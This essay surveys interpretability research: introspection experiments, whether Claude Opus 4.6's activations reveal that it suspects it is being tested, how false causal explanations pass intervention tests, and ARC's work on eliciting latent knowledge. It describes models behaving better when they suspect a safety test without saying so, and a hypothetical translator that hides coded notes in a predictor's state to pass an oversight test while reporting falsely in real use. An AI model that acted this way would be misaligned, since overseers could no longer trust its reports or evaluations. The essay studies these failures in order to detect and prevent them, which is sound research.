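A self-report can depend on the model's internal state and still be misleading. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, and the model's later output described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector at an earlier point, the output described the word as intended. The vector changed what the model reported about its intentions, but Lindsey had chosen the word both times.

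Later studies repeated the main experiment on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two larger models with 821. The figures for Qwen and Llama are the highest at any layer and exclude incoherent answers.

| Model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
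|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before post-training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

In the third row, Gemma had not yet been through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. For the second row, researchers removed the direction in the assistant's activations that leads to refusals, and correct detections rose far more than false alarms. This suggests that the unmodified assistant often detects an injection but denies it, perhaps because its training discourages claims about having thoughts.

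All the models detected injections much more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong word, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Identification also fell sharply when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer. They conclude that the model notices something unusual without knowing what it is. When it correctly says "I detect a thought about bread", they attribute the word "bread" mostly to steering, because the injected vector makes that word more likely anyway.

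Some models may not actually detect injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer yes to any question, including "Can humans breathe underwater?", and that this fully explained its apparent detections. Qwen3-235B showed little of this bias on general questions, but at many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections in itself clearly more often, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

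Other results are harder to attribute to a bias towards yes. Gemma detected both the difference between two concept vectors and its exact opposite for about a quarter of the tested pairs of detectable concepts. A single direction that promotes "yes" couldn't produce both detections. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the vector before the model wrote anything, and the model still detected it, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reviews this work and adds a new test. The review also points out that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a manipulation of their input. It recommends comparing each injection with a control that disturbs the model equally.

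*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) used such controls when injecting states representing pain into a model. The states changed the model's behaviour, a probe could still read them where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name them without error. But without that training, the model didn't report them more often than it did with matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it.

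A model's report also depends on the examples in its prompt. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad asked three open models about emotion-like states while intervening on their activations. Konrad then kept the intervention fixed and added demonstrations whose answers belonged to a different source. The reports moved towards those answers, but less so when the prompt explicitly tied the question to the current intervention. This reverses the usual test, in which the state changes and the input stays the same. A faithful report should change in the usual test but not in Konrad's. High accuracy with one set of demonstrations doesn't show that a model's reports would meet both conditions.

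### Does the model think it is being tested?

In practice, researchers want to read states that nobody planted. A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they ran the NLA at 50 random positions in the model's responses, and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the explanations changed to match.

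The first comparison was between tests and real use. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Of 50 transcripts of real coding work, two counted as aware. The readings therefore distinguish tests from real use, but a verbalizer that recovered the input and recognised a test would produce the same pattern. Some explanations named the benchmark, which a verbalizer copied from Opus 4.6 could do from its own knowledge. The two coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic of a text can be enough to trigger a positive reading.

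The second was to have Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. The task stays the same, so the subject matter can't be the cause. Text inversion could still explain the result, since anyone reading the rewritten question would also find it less like a test.

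Only the third change acted on the state directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a steering vector from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't, and applied it at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the awareness readings and subtracting it lowered them. The subtraction is more informative because the prompt still looked like a test, so a translator that only recovered the prompt should still have described one.

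This argument has two gaps. The model wrote new responses under steering, so the text at the 50 positions may have changed along with the state. The vector was also present at the layer the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may simply have described the vector. In that case, the result would show that the NLA can read a planted "this is a test" signal, but not that the same signal is a belief that guides the model's behaviour when it occurs naturally. Researchers could close the first gap by replaying identical responses with and without the vector. They could address the second by checking whether the unsteered readings predict which transcripts the model would have handled differently if it had taken them for real use.

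Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA has less opportunity to guess than a model questioned about the whole transcript, because it receives one activation at a time. That probably helps, but one activation can still reveal a lot of text. Li and colleagues found that reconstructing the input from a single activation was enough to match one kind of translator on about half of the tasks. NLA explanations also sometimes quote the input word for word.

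The readings also don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. The rule that a transcript counts as showing awareness if one position in 50 does is arbitrary, and it can miss suspicions that the model states openly. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the NLA readings showed awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. The responses were thousands of words or word fragments long, so the random positions often missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions with one another.

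## Can a wrong translation pass the test?

An explanation passes an intervention test when the network's answers after a swap match the ones the explanation predicts. But the alignment map determines what each swap does to the network, and researchers usually train the map to produce this match. A flexible enough map can produce it whatever the network computes. Even a simple map, such as a rotation, can sometimes do so by joining two parts of the network's state that the network never joins.

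### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under a few conditions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Here, an algorithm is a causal model that gives the right answers, and the interventions are swaps, which use only values that some input produces.

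The proof constructs a suitable map. Take the network that adds *x*, *y* and *z*, and suppose that it really adds the first two numbers and then the third. A false explanation has a variable *T* = *y* + *z* and an output *x* + *T*. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), swapping *T* sets it to 12, so the false explanation predicts 1 + 12 = 13. A map can pass this test as follows:

1. It rewrites each activation as a new list of numbers, in which every entry takes a different value for every input. Each entry then identifies the input by itself, like a serial number.
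2. One entry stands for *T*. After the swap, this entry identifies the source, and the other entries still identify the base.
3. No ordinary input produces such a mixed list, so the map can turn it back into any activation that no input uses. The mathematician picks one from which the later layers output 13.

The same trick works for every other pair, and the proof repeats it layer by layer. The network never computes *y* + *z*. The map is in effect a lookup table of the explanation's predictions, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an answer.

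The theorem needs five conditions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

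There are more real numbers than texts, so there are always enough serial numbers and unused activations for the map. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, if we ignore rounding, untrained transformers (the networks behind current language models) almost certainly give distinct inputs distinct activations. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare in practice. The conditions therefore exclude few of the networks that people want to explain.

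The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Training might not find it, and a map that training does find might fail on new inputs.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues next tried to find such alignment maps by training reversible neural networks. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task from the GPT-2 example about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm chooses the answer using one variable, which records the order in which the names appear.

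These maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the solution must have come from the maps.

The largest model started to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before training began, so its score didn't show whether the model had learned anything. Linear maps, the kind that DAS uses, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy, which counts in their favour. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps can learn part of a task themselves.

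Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. On the matching task with two pairs of objects, linear maps score much worse in a small network's third layer than in its first. This difference seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results. Flexible maps score nearly perfectly in all three layers.

The maps failed for only one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. None scored much above 50%. Further tests suggested that the network's state did identify the object, but that the map was too small to use this information. So a map can be hard to find even when it must exist, and a low score with a flexible map doesn't refute an explanation either.

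### Replies to the theorem

The simplest reply is to restrict the map to a rotation, which can't act as a lookup table. But this is justified only if the network stores the variable along straight directions, and some networks don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, though they knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model. If large models do have such variables, rotations will miss them, but if researchers use more flexible maps to find them, a high score may come from the map rather than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes its title from this problem.

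Because of this dilemma, it is hard to interpret the higher scores that non-linear alignments get on facts about cities. Researchers had the same argument about probes, where a more flexible classifier always finds more information. Sutter and colleagues point out that nobody settled that argument, and recommend choosing the map case by case. Fitting the same kind of map to the same network with random weights would be a useful control. In the Pythia experiment, this control would have scored 100% and revealed the problem immediately.

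Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. The maps had learned to handle particular names without capturing how the model handles names in general. The same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same material as the training set, would not have revealed the failure on new names.

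Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and reconsider what it means to implement an algorithm. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that loose definitions of "implementing a computation" make the idea trivial. Geiger and colleagues say the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because anyone who had the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. Besides explaining behaviour we have already observed, we usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on a task that nobody has fully specified.

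A circuit for the matching task illustrates this. Its variable *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, and its variable *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but a translation can define one from *D*₁ and *D*₂, because the second pair matches exactly when they agree. This translation is correct on every input. However, to set "the first pair matches" to true, we would have to fix *D*₁ at true and also rewire *D*₂ to depend only on the second pair.

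Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really compare the pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues trace that intuition to what an explanation lets us predict. If a child compares each pair and then compares the results, we can expect them to still manage if the second pair is arrows instead of faces, as long as they can tell up from down. A translation that depends on rewiring the system gives us much less reason to expect this.

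I find this the most useful of the replies for judging translators because it separates control from explanation. Any map that works on known inputs is enough to steer a network on those inputs, but finding out whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault requires a translation that holds on inputs nobody can label. Requiring the translation to generalise doesn't provide a way to test whether it does, and the next result shows that a false translation can meet a fairly strict version of this requirement.

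### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that false explanations can also pass the test with linear maps. Their construction uses two directions in a network's activations. A *discriminative direction* separates two kinds of input, and a *steering direction* changes the output when the activation is moved along it. A *parasite feature* combines the two, so that a swap turns the difference between the inputs into a change in the output, although the network itself does not connect them.

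Their example concerns English grammar. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They add one neuron to the model, which records the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. No later layer reads this neuron, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. They then consider the absurd explanation that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

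Suppose the model says "are" when its number coordinate is above zero and "is" when it is below, and that singular subjects set this coordinate to −0.4. Take a rotation whose first direction lies at 45 degrees, halfway between the gender neuron and the number coordinate. Swapping along this direction gives the base the source's *sum* of the two values but keeps the base's own *difference* between them:

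| | Gender neuron | Number coordinate | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.4 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.4 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.6 | are |

The sum rises from −1.4 to 0.6, so each value rises by 1. Swapping in a woman therefore changes the verb from "is" to "are", as the explanation predicts. But swapping either the gender neuron or the number coordinate alone would change nothing, because no later layer uses the neuron and both sentences have the same value for the coordinate.

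This explanation is easy to reject because the unmodified model outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The danger is a wrong explanation that sounds plausible and fits the model's ordinary outputs.

### When parasites exist

A rotation has to read and write along the same direction. An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so it can read the difference between two inputs along one direction, *r*, and write it along another, *w*:

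*h*_new = *h*_base + [*r* · (*h*_source − *h*_base)] *w*

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can make the network match the false explanation whenever three assumptions hold:

- **Steering:** pushing the activation far enough one way along some direction always gives one output, and pushing it far enough the other way gives the other output.
- **Discrimination:** along some other direction, the two kinds of input lie on opposite sides of a gap.
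- **Separation:** inputs of the same kind lie close together along the discriminative direction, compared with how far activations can move along the steering direction before the output changes.

The last assumption guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists for the map. Suppose that one kind of input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 along the discriminative direction and the other kind between −0.9 and −1.1. Suppose also that every activation lies at 0.4 or −0.4 along the steering direction, and that the output is certain beyond 0.1 on either side of zero. Inputs of different kinds differ by at least 1.8, and a swap between them may have to move the activation from −0.4 to 0.1, a distance of 0.5. The multiplier must therefore be at least 0.5 / 1.8, or about 0.28. Inputs of the same kind differ by at most 0.2, and a swap between them must not move the activation as far as the threshold, which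 is 0.3 away. The multiplier must therefore be below 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and any value between these two limits works.

In general, with *gap* for the smallest distance to a threshold and *spread* for the largest difference between inputs of the same kind, the condition is

*gap* / *spread* > (*max* + *threshold*) / (2 × *separation*)

where *max* is the furthest that any activation lies along the steering direction, and *separation* is the least distance of either kind of input from the midpoint between them. In the example, this is 1.5 > 0.28.

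The condition requires only that the two directions be different, so they can be completely unrelated. A similar theorem covers rotations, but its assumptions are stricter. A rotation can't enlarge a small difference, so the two kinds of input must already lie further apart than the distance the steering has to cover. The gender example meets this requirement.

Sutter and colleagues also found parasites in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than DAS. In Pythia-1B, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer, a swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the original one by about 17, compared with about eight for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied these odds by about 13, so allowing only rotations does not rule out parasites.

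Another test used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B's answer should depend on the adjectives, but the map made it depend on the topic. Swapping in the topic of a sentence about a meal pushed the answer for a sentence about a concert towards "negative", even when both sentences were positive. On average, swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other one by 37. The nouns and adjectives in the test had not appeared in the map's training, so a parasite can generalise to new words, unlike the lookup-style maps for Pythia. The directions it connects are real and apply to many inputs, but the connection between them is false.

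### The carried one

Sutter and colleagues found a wrong translation for two-digit addition that looks like a discovery. The proposed causal model has a variable for the carried one, and searches using rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, then replacing the base's value for this variable with the source's should remove the carry and change the answer to 81.

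Such swaps worked well with the slightly more flexible map, especially at layer 20. From the score alone, someone could have concluded that the earlier failures came from using rotations and that the carry variable was present all along.

Further tests suggest otherwise. The researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and had Llama do ordinary addition. If Llama relied on this subspace to carry, it should have gotten most sums with a carry wrong, but its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% (±0.13 points) over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than random removal would explain, so the subspace may contribute something, but removing it caused only about three extra mistakes per thousand sums.

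A known weakness of this test is that later layers of a language model sometimes compensate for a missing component. A small drop is therefore strong evidence that the model can do without the subspace, but the model may still normally use it.

In the most damaging test, the researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. No account of addition would predict these effects, but at least 96.6% of the swaps worked for every number. Llama can't be using the carry to add all of these amounts. If the map succeeds equally well when the explanation is certainly false, its success with 10 is no evidence that the explanation is true.

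The definition of a parasite is partly informal. It requires the two directions to be "causally unrelated", and Sutter and colleagues give only conditions that should usually be enough to establish this. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English grammar. But a carry and an increase of ten are related in arithmetic, so the verdict on Llama depends on the experiments. That verdict covers only this subspace, and Llama may still represent the carry in some other form.

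### Mapping the space around the inputs

Sutter and colleagues propose a geometric check. The map's last step leaves two coordinates, which define a plane. They move the activation of a randomly chosen prompt to each point in this plane and record how the output changes. They then mark where ordinary prompts lie.

For a genuine feature, ordinary prompts lie inside the matching output regions. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, sentences with plural subjects lie in the region where the model favours plural verbs, and sentences with singular subjects lie in the region where it favours singular verbs. The same direction can both separate the prompts and steer the output.

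For the two parasites, by contrast, both kinds of prompt lie in a region where the output doesn't change, though they are separated along one diagonal. The regions where the output does change lie along the perpendicular diagonal. To change Llama's answer from 91 to 81, the swap has to move the activation to a place where activations from sums without a carry don't lie.

I put more weight on where the prompts lie than on the right angle. The linear part of the map stretches the plane, so an angle in the plane may differ from the angle in the network's own activations, but the stretching doesn't move a prompt out of its region. The picture also suggests a simple test that can be run without a plot. If both kinds of prompt lie where nothing changes, copying both coordinates from the source should have no effect, even though copying only one changes the answer.

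### The dispute over patching illusions

An earlier dispute concerned a special case of this problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) studied swaps inside the layers where a language model computes a long list of neuron values and then multiplies it by a matrix to get a shorter list. Changing the neuron values along some directions, which make up the matrix's *null space*, doesn't change the shorter list, so it has no effect on anything later in the model.

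The illusion requires two directions. One lies in the null space and tracks some feature of the input. The other is *dormant*, meaning that activations hardly vary along it on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if they did. Swapping activations along the diagonal between them makes the feature activate the dormant direction. This changes the output, so the layer appears to carry the feature.

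Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion because the effect disappears when they swap only the part of the direction that later layers can read. They also argue that such subspaces should be common. If one component of a model passes a feature to a later component, the layers in between tend to contain a subspace that appears to carry the feature, whether or not those layers help pass it on.

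*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) splits the swapped direction into the same two parts but disputes the conclusion. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, a genuine feature may well lie partly in the null space of a later layer, because a network need not store a feature only in directions that affect the next matrix's output, so using the null space is not evidence that an explanation is false.

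Both sides are partly right, as two small examples show. Suppose a network stores a feature equally in two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. The feature's direction lies partly in the null space, but swapping the second coordinate alone still changes the output, because that coordinate varies with the feature. Now suppose that only the first coordinate varies with the feature and the second stays constant. Swapping along the diagonal, the direction that weights both coordinates equally, changes the output, but swapping the second coordinate alone does nothing. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that involvement of the null space doesn't show that a feature is false, but the test that Makelov and colleagues used does distinguish the two cases.

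Parasites are harder to detect. The discriminative direction may carry information that the model uses for another task, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs, as in the grammar example, where plural subjects regularly push the number coordinate above zero. Checking for null spaces and dormant directions would therefore miss many parasites.

### States that the model never enters

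A swap can also mislead because it puts the network into a state that no input produces. The AND network always gave the right answer but failed its test for this reason. Such states can also let a wrong translation pass. The theorem about flexible maps depends on this, since every false pass in its proof goes through an activation that no ordinary input produces.

Grant and colleagues call these unusual states *divergent representations*. According to Sutter and colleagues, their work distinguishes harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless if the unusual part of the state lies in a null space, where it can't affect the output. It is pernicious if the state activates a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use, because the swap then measures how that pathway behaves. The dormant direction in a patching illusion is an example of pernicious divergence.

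It makes sense to check whether the states after a swap resemble those that ordinary inputs produce, but some parasites would pass this check. In the grammar example, the swap sets the number coordinate to 0.6, a value that a plural subject might produce. Only the gender neuron, at 0, is unusual, and no later layer uses it. The state is suspicious because it came from a sentence about one man, even though ordinary inputs may produce similar states.

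### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from a strange pattern in published results, where copying a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than copying the whole activation. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. In other work, a single learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole activation scores 100%. Researchers have taken such scores to mean that the learned part isolates the concept more cleanly.

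Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the grammar example, swapping along the chosen diagonal raises the number coordinate by 1, and swapping along the other lowers it by 1. Copying the whole activation does both, so the coordinate doesn't change.

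Much of the excess comes from how researchers train the map. The usual loss for DAS keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with an exaggerated effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, rewarding the map for matching the effect of replacing the whole input instead of exceeding it. Across fourteen models, this reduced the effect just before the output from far above that of replacing the whole input to close to it. In earlier layers, DAS with the usual loss produced effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing attention patterns in later layers.

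Copying the whole activation is therefore a good control, because it involves no training and so the learned map can't have produced the effect. If a learned direction has a larger effect than the full copy, it may still reflect a real feature that training exaggerated, but the extra effect shouldn't count as evidence. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide this problem because it measures only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

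The comparison works best when the explanation predicts the source's own answer. It is less useful for a variable such as the position of the correct option, where copying everything also copies the source's letters and should give a different answer.

### Several explanations of the same network

More than one explanation can pass the test, so a pass is weaker evidence that any one of them is right. According to Sutter and colleagues, work by Méloux and colleagues shows that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. In the addition experiment, for example, the same layer of Llama passed tests for a carry that changes the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 10.

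Competing explanations are sometimes compatible, for example when one just describes the network in more detail than another. In the addition experiment, they contradict each other, and we can't use the scores to choose between them. Even a unique match wouldn't show that an explanation is correct because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, the match could still depend on a parasite.

Researchers can make the test harder by including answers they know are wrong. Before they trust a map that makes the carry change an answer by 10, they can try to find the same kind of map that makes it change the answer by 7. If they succeed, the map is flexible enough to fit a wrong answer, and they still need other evidence about how the model adds.

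## Would interventions expose a translator that says only what a human would believe?

The tests described so far need somebody to write down how the answer should be computed, which is possible for addition or English grammar. Nobody can do this for the SmartVault, where the predictor may represent tricks that no person understands. In early 2022, Abram Demski proposed an intervention test for such cases, in which the translator's own answers determine what to change in the predictor's state.

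Demski's proposal won a prize in a contest the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held for ways to elicit latent knowledge. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed by then. Demski was the only winner in the category of using the translator to define interventions.

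### How the test works

*ELK Thought Dump* (Demski, 2022) starts from the idea that a translation is correct if changes on one side have the same consequences as the matching changes on the other. This is close to the definition of causal abstraction, but in Demski's test the translator determines what to change, and people judge the result using their ordinary understanding of the world instead of a causal model.

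ARC describes the test roughly as follows:

1. Run the predictor on an input and record its internal state, *s*.
2. Choose a question *Q* and an answer *A* that the translator doesn't currently give.
3. Find the smallest change to *s* that makes the translator answer *A*.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that is downstream of the change.
5. Ask the translator other questions about the new state, without telling it what changed.
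6. Have a person judge whether its answers are plausible, given *A*.

If *T*(*s*, *Q*) is the translator's answer to *Q* in state *s*, step 3 looks for the state *s*′ that minimises

*d*(*s*, *s*′) subject to *T*(*s*′, *Q*) = *A*

where *d* measures the size of the change, for example by counting how many numbers differ. Training would then favour translators whose answers people find plausible, both in ordinary states and in altered ones.

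In Demski's own version, the translator also makes the change. It answers each question separately, so that it can't work out from earlier questions which change somebody requested.

### A theft that doesn't show on camera

Suppose the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay in the SmartVault. A person asks for a state in which the diamond is gone but the predicted video is exactly the same.

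A direct translator outputs that the diamond is gone only if the predictor's variables place it somewhere else. If the change only removed the diamond, step 4 would produce a video of an empty pedestal, so the change must also preserve the picture, for example by adding a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond. When the person asks further questions, the direct translator uses the new variables to answer that the diamond is in a robber's pack and that a screen is blocking the camera, which fits the request.

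A human simulator bases its answers only on the actions and the video. If neither changes, its answer can't change, so step 3 finds nothing. In Demski's version, the part of the translator that makes changes might understand the predictor well enough to create a real theft. But the part that answers questions would still rely on the video, which shows a diamond, and answer that the diamond was in the room. The person would know this is wrong because they asked for a theft.

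The same thing happens with follow-up questions. In the earlier example, tampering had a 1% chance and the video showed a diamond with probability 0.901, so an onlooker who sees the diamond should put the chance of tampering at 0.01 / 0.901, or about 1.1%. But for somebody who knows the diamond is gone, only tampering can explain the video, so the chance is 100%. A translator that simulates the onlooker will say the camera is almost certainly fine.

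The video has to stay the same because, if the person asked only for a theft, a human simulator could pass by making the video show an empty pedestal. Its later answers would then all be right, since anyone watching the video could tell there had been a theft.

Unlike asking people to stage thefts and label the results, the test can cover tricks that people couldn't devise. The person requested a scenario in which the diamond is gone, so they know it is gone however complicated the theft is. But they know nothing else about the scenario for certain, so if the translator describes how the robber got in, they can judge only whether the story sounds plausible.

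Demski accepts this limitation and argues that plausibility should still give some information about which translators are good. But a direct translator will sometimes report something true that people find implausible, and training will penalise it for this. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

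### When the answer has no fixed place

ARC gives two counterexamples to the proposal. One is that there may be no good way to carry out step 3. Changing a fact in the predictor's state is much easier if the translator is *local*, meaning that each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. ARC doubts that a direct translator can always be local. For example, a predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in an internal language, and each claim's place in the list might depend on which other facts the predictor noticed first. The translator would then have to search the list to answer each question.

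Suppose the list includes "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the pedestal is carrying the diamond's weight". The smallest change that makes a direct translator say the diamond is gone might be to insert "not" in the first claim. If the predictor computed the weight separately, recomputing won't correct the second claim. The translator will then report that the diamond is gone but its weight is still on the pedestal. This accurately translates a contradictory state, but a person would probably mark it wrong.

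Adversarial attacks are another reason to distrust the smallest change. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes two ways to make an image classifier answer "gibbon" instead of "panda". One is to replace the picture with a picture of a gibbon, and the other is to add a little meaningless noise that exploits a shortcut in the network. A search for the smallest change will tend to find the noise.

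*Line of Sight* (2025) examined the effects of such noise inside a model that answers questions about images. The researchers optimised changes to an image until the model named a different object. The noise usually altered hundreds of the model's features, and those that changed most seemed random instead of matching the new answer, as the researchers had hoped. The noise also worked poorly with other prompts. This is only an analogy, because the search changed the image and not the model's internal state, but it suggests that step 3 could flip a direct translator's answer without producing anything like a theft.

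### The coded note

The other counterexample is more serious because a bad translator passes the test. Demski described a version of it in the original post. The translator uses one part of the predictor's state to store notes on what people have asked it to change. If asked to add a theft, it can note that one happened and later answer as if that were true, without creating the theft.

In ARC's version, a search makes the change, and the translator treats a fixed part of the predictor's computation as a "signal":

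- If the signal looks normal, the translator answers as a human simulator.
- If the signal has an unusual value, the translator decodes it as a description of a counterfactual, such as "the diamond is gone, but the video is the same". It then works out what a person who knew this would say after watching the video.

This translator passes the theft test. Once it has decoded the note, it simulates a person who knows about the theft, so it reports that the diamond is gone and that somebody has tampered with the camera. Its answers may even score better than a direct translator's, because they always match what people expect. In real use, nobody has altered the signal, so the translator goes back to simulating an ordinary onlooker and reports that the diamond is safe even when it has been stolen.

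Keeping the request secret doesn't prevent this, because the altered state itself contains the message.

The note can also be the smallest change that works. If people choose from 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, there are 10,000 counterfactuals. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns, so changing one number is enough to identify any of the counterfactuals. A real theft would probably change many more numbers, because the predictor has to represent the missing diamond, the robber and the screen. Measuring the change by distance, rather than by how many numbers change, doesn't solve the problem, since the translator could respond to very small differences in the signal.

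Neither Demski nor ARC shows that training would produce such a translator. ARC looks for a plausible way a proposal could fail, and treats finding one as enough to show that the proposal doesn't work in the worst case. A translator that reads notes is more complicated than an ordinary human simulator, so training would favour it only if it were still easier to learn than direct translation.

But training could arrive at it gradually. Suppose a human simulator's answer happens to depend slightly on some irrelevant number. The search in step 3 would use that number, and training would then reward any adjustment that made the translator's other answers fit the change. Codes can develop without anyone designing them, as they did in Dingeto's small artificial models.

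### Can the note be removed?

A translator can protect a note from noise by repeating it. This limits what researchers could achieve by adding small random changes to the state before step 5, or by penalising translators whose answers change more under noise in altered states than in ordinary ones. Suppose the noise flips each stored bit with a probability of 20%. With 15 copies of each bit, a translator that takes the majority value would misread a bit only about 0.4% of the time. A 14-bit note, long enough to identify one of 10,000 counterfactuals, would survive intact about 94% of the time. Noise may also harm a direct translator more than one that relies on a note, because a direct translator's answers depend on the details of the state that the noise disturbs.

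**Penalizing the size of the change** makes things worse by itself, because the note is so small. It helps more when combined with noise, because the note then needs many copies. At one bit per number, the note above would take up 210 numbers. A real theft that changes only 100 numbers is now the smaller change, but if the predictor's knowledge is scattered and a theft changes 5,000, the note is still smaller. This repair therefore depends on the predictor storing its facts fairly locally, which ARC doubts we can assume.

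One translator could make the change and another could answer the questions. If each uses its own code, the second can't read the first one's note, which is also why replacing the reconstructor exposed the codes in Dingeto's models. But translators trained in similar ways might develop the same code or learn to decode each other's, and rewarding them for consistent answers could encourage this. When two translators disagree, the test also doesn't show which is at fault. ARC similarly objects that choosing translators that agree with one another helps only if some of them are already direct translators, and that if training favours a particular human simulator, that simulator may benefit most from the rule.

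Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant called "P", won prizes for proposing to compress the predictor's state. The compressed version should contain enough information to answer questions about the world but not enough to work out what a person would see and believe. If this were combined with Demski's test, one translator would alter the full state and another would answer from the compressed version. Compression might discard the note, because the note has nothing to do with the world.

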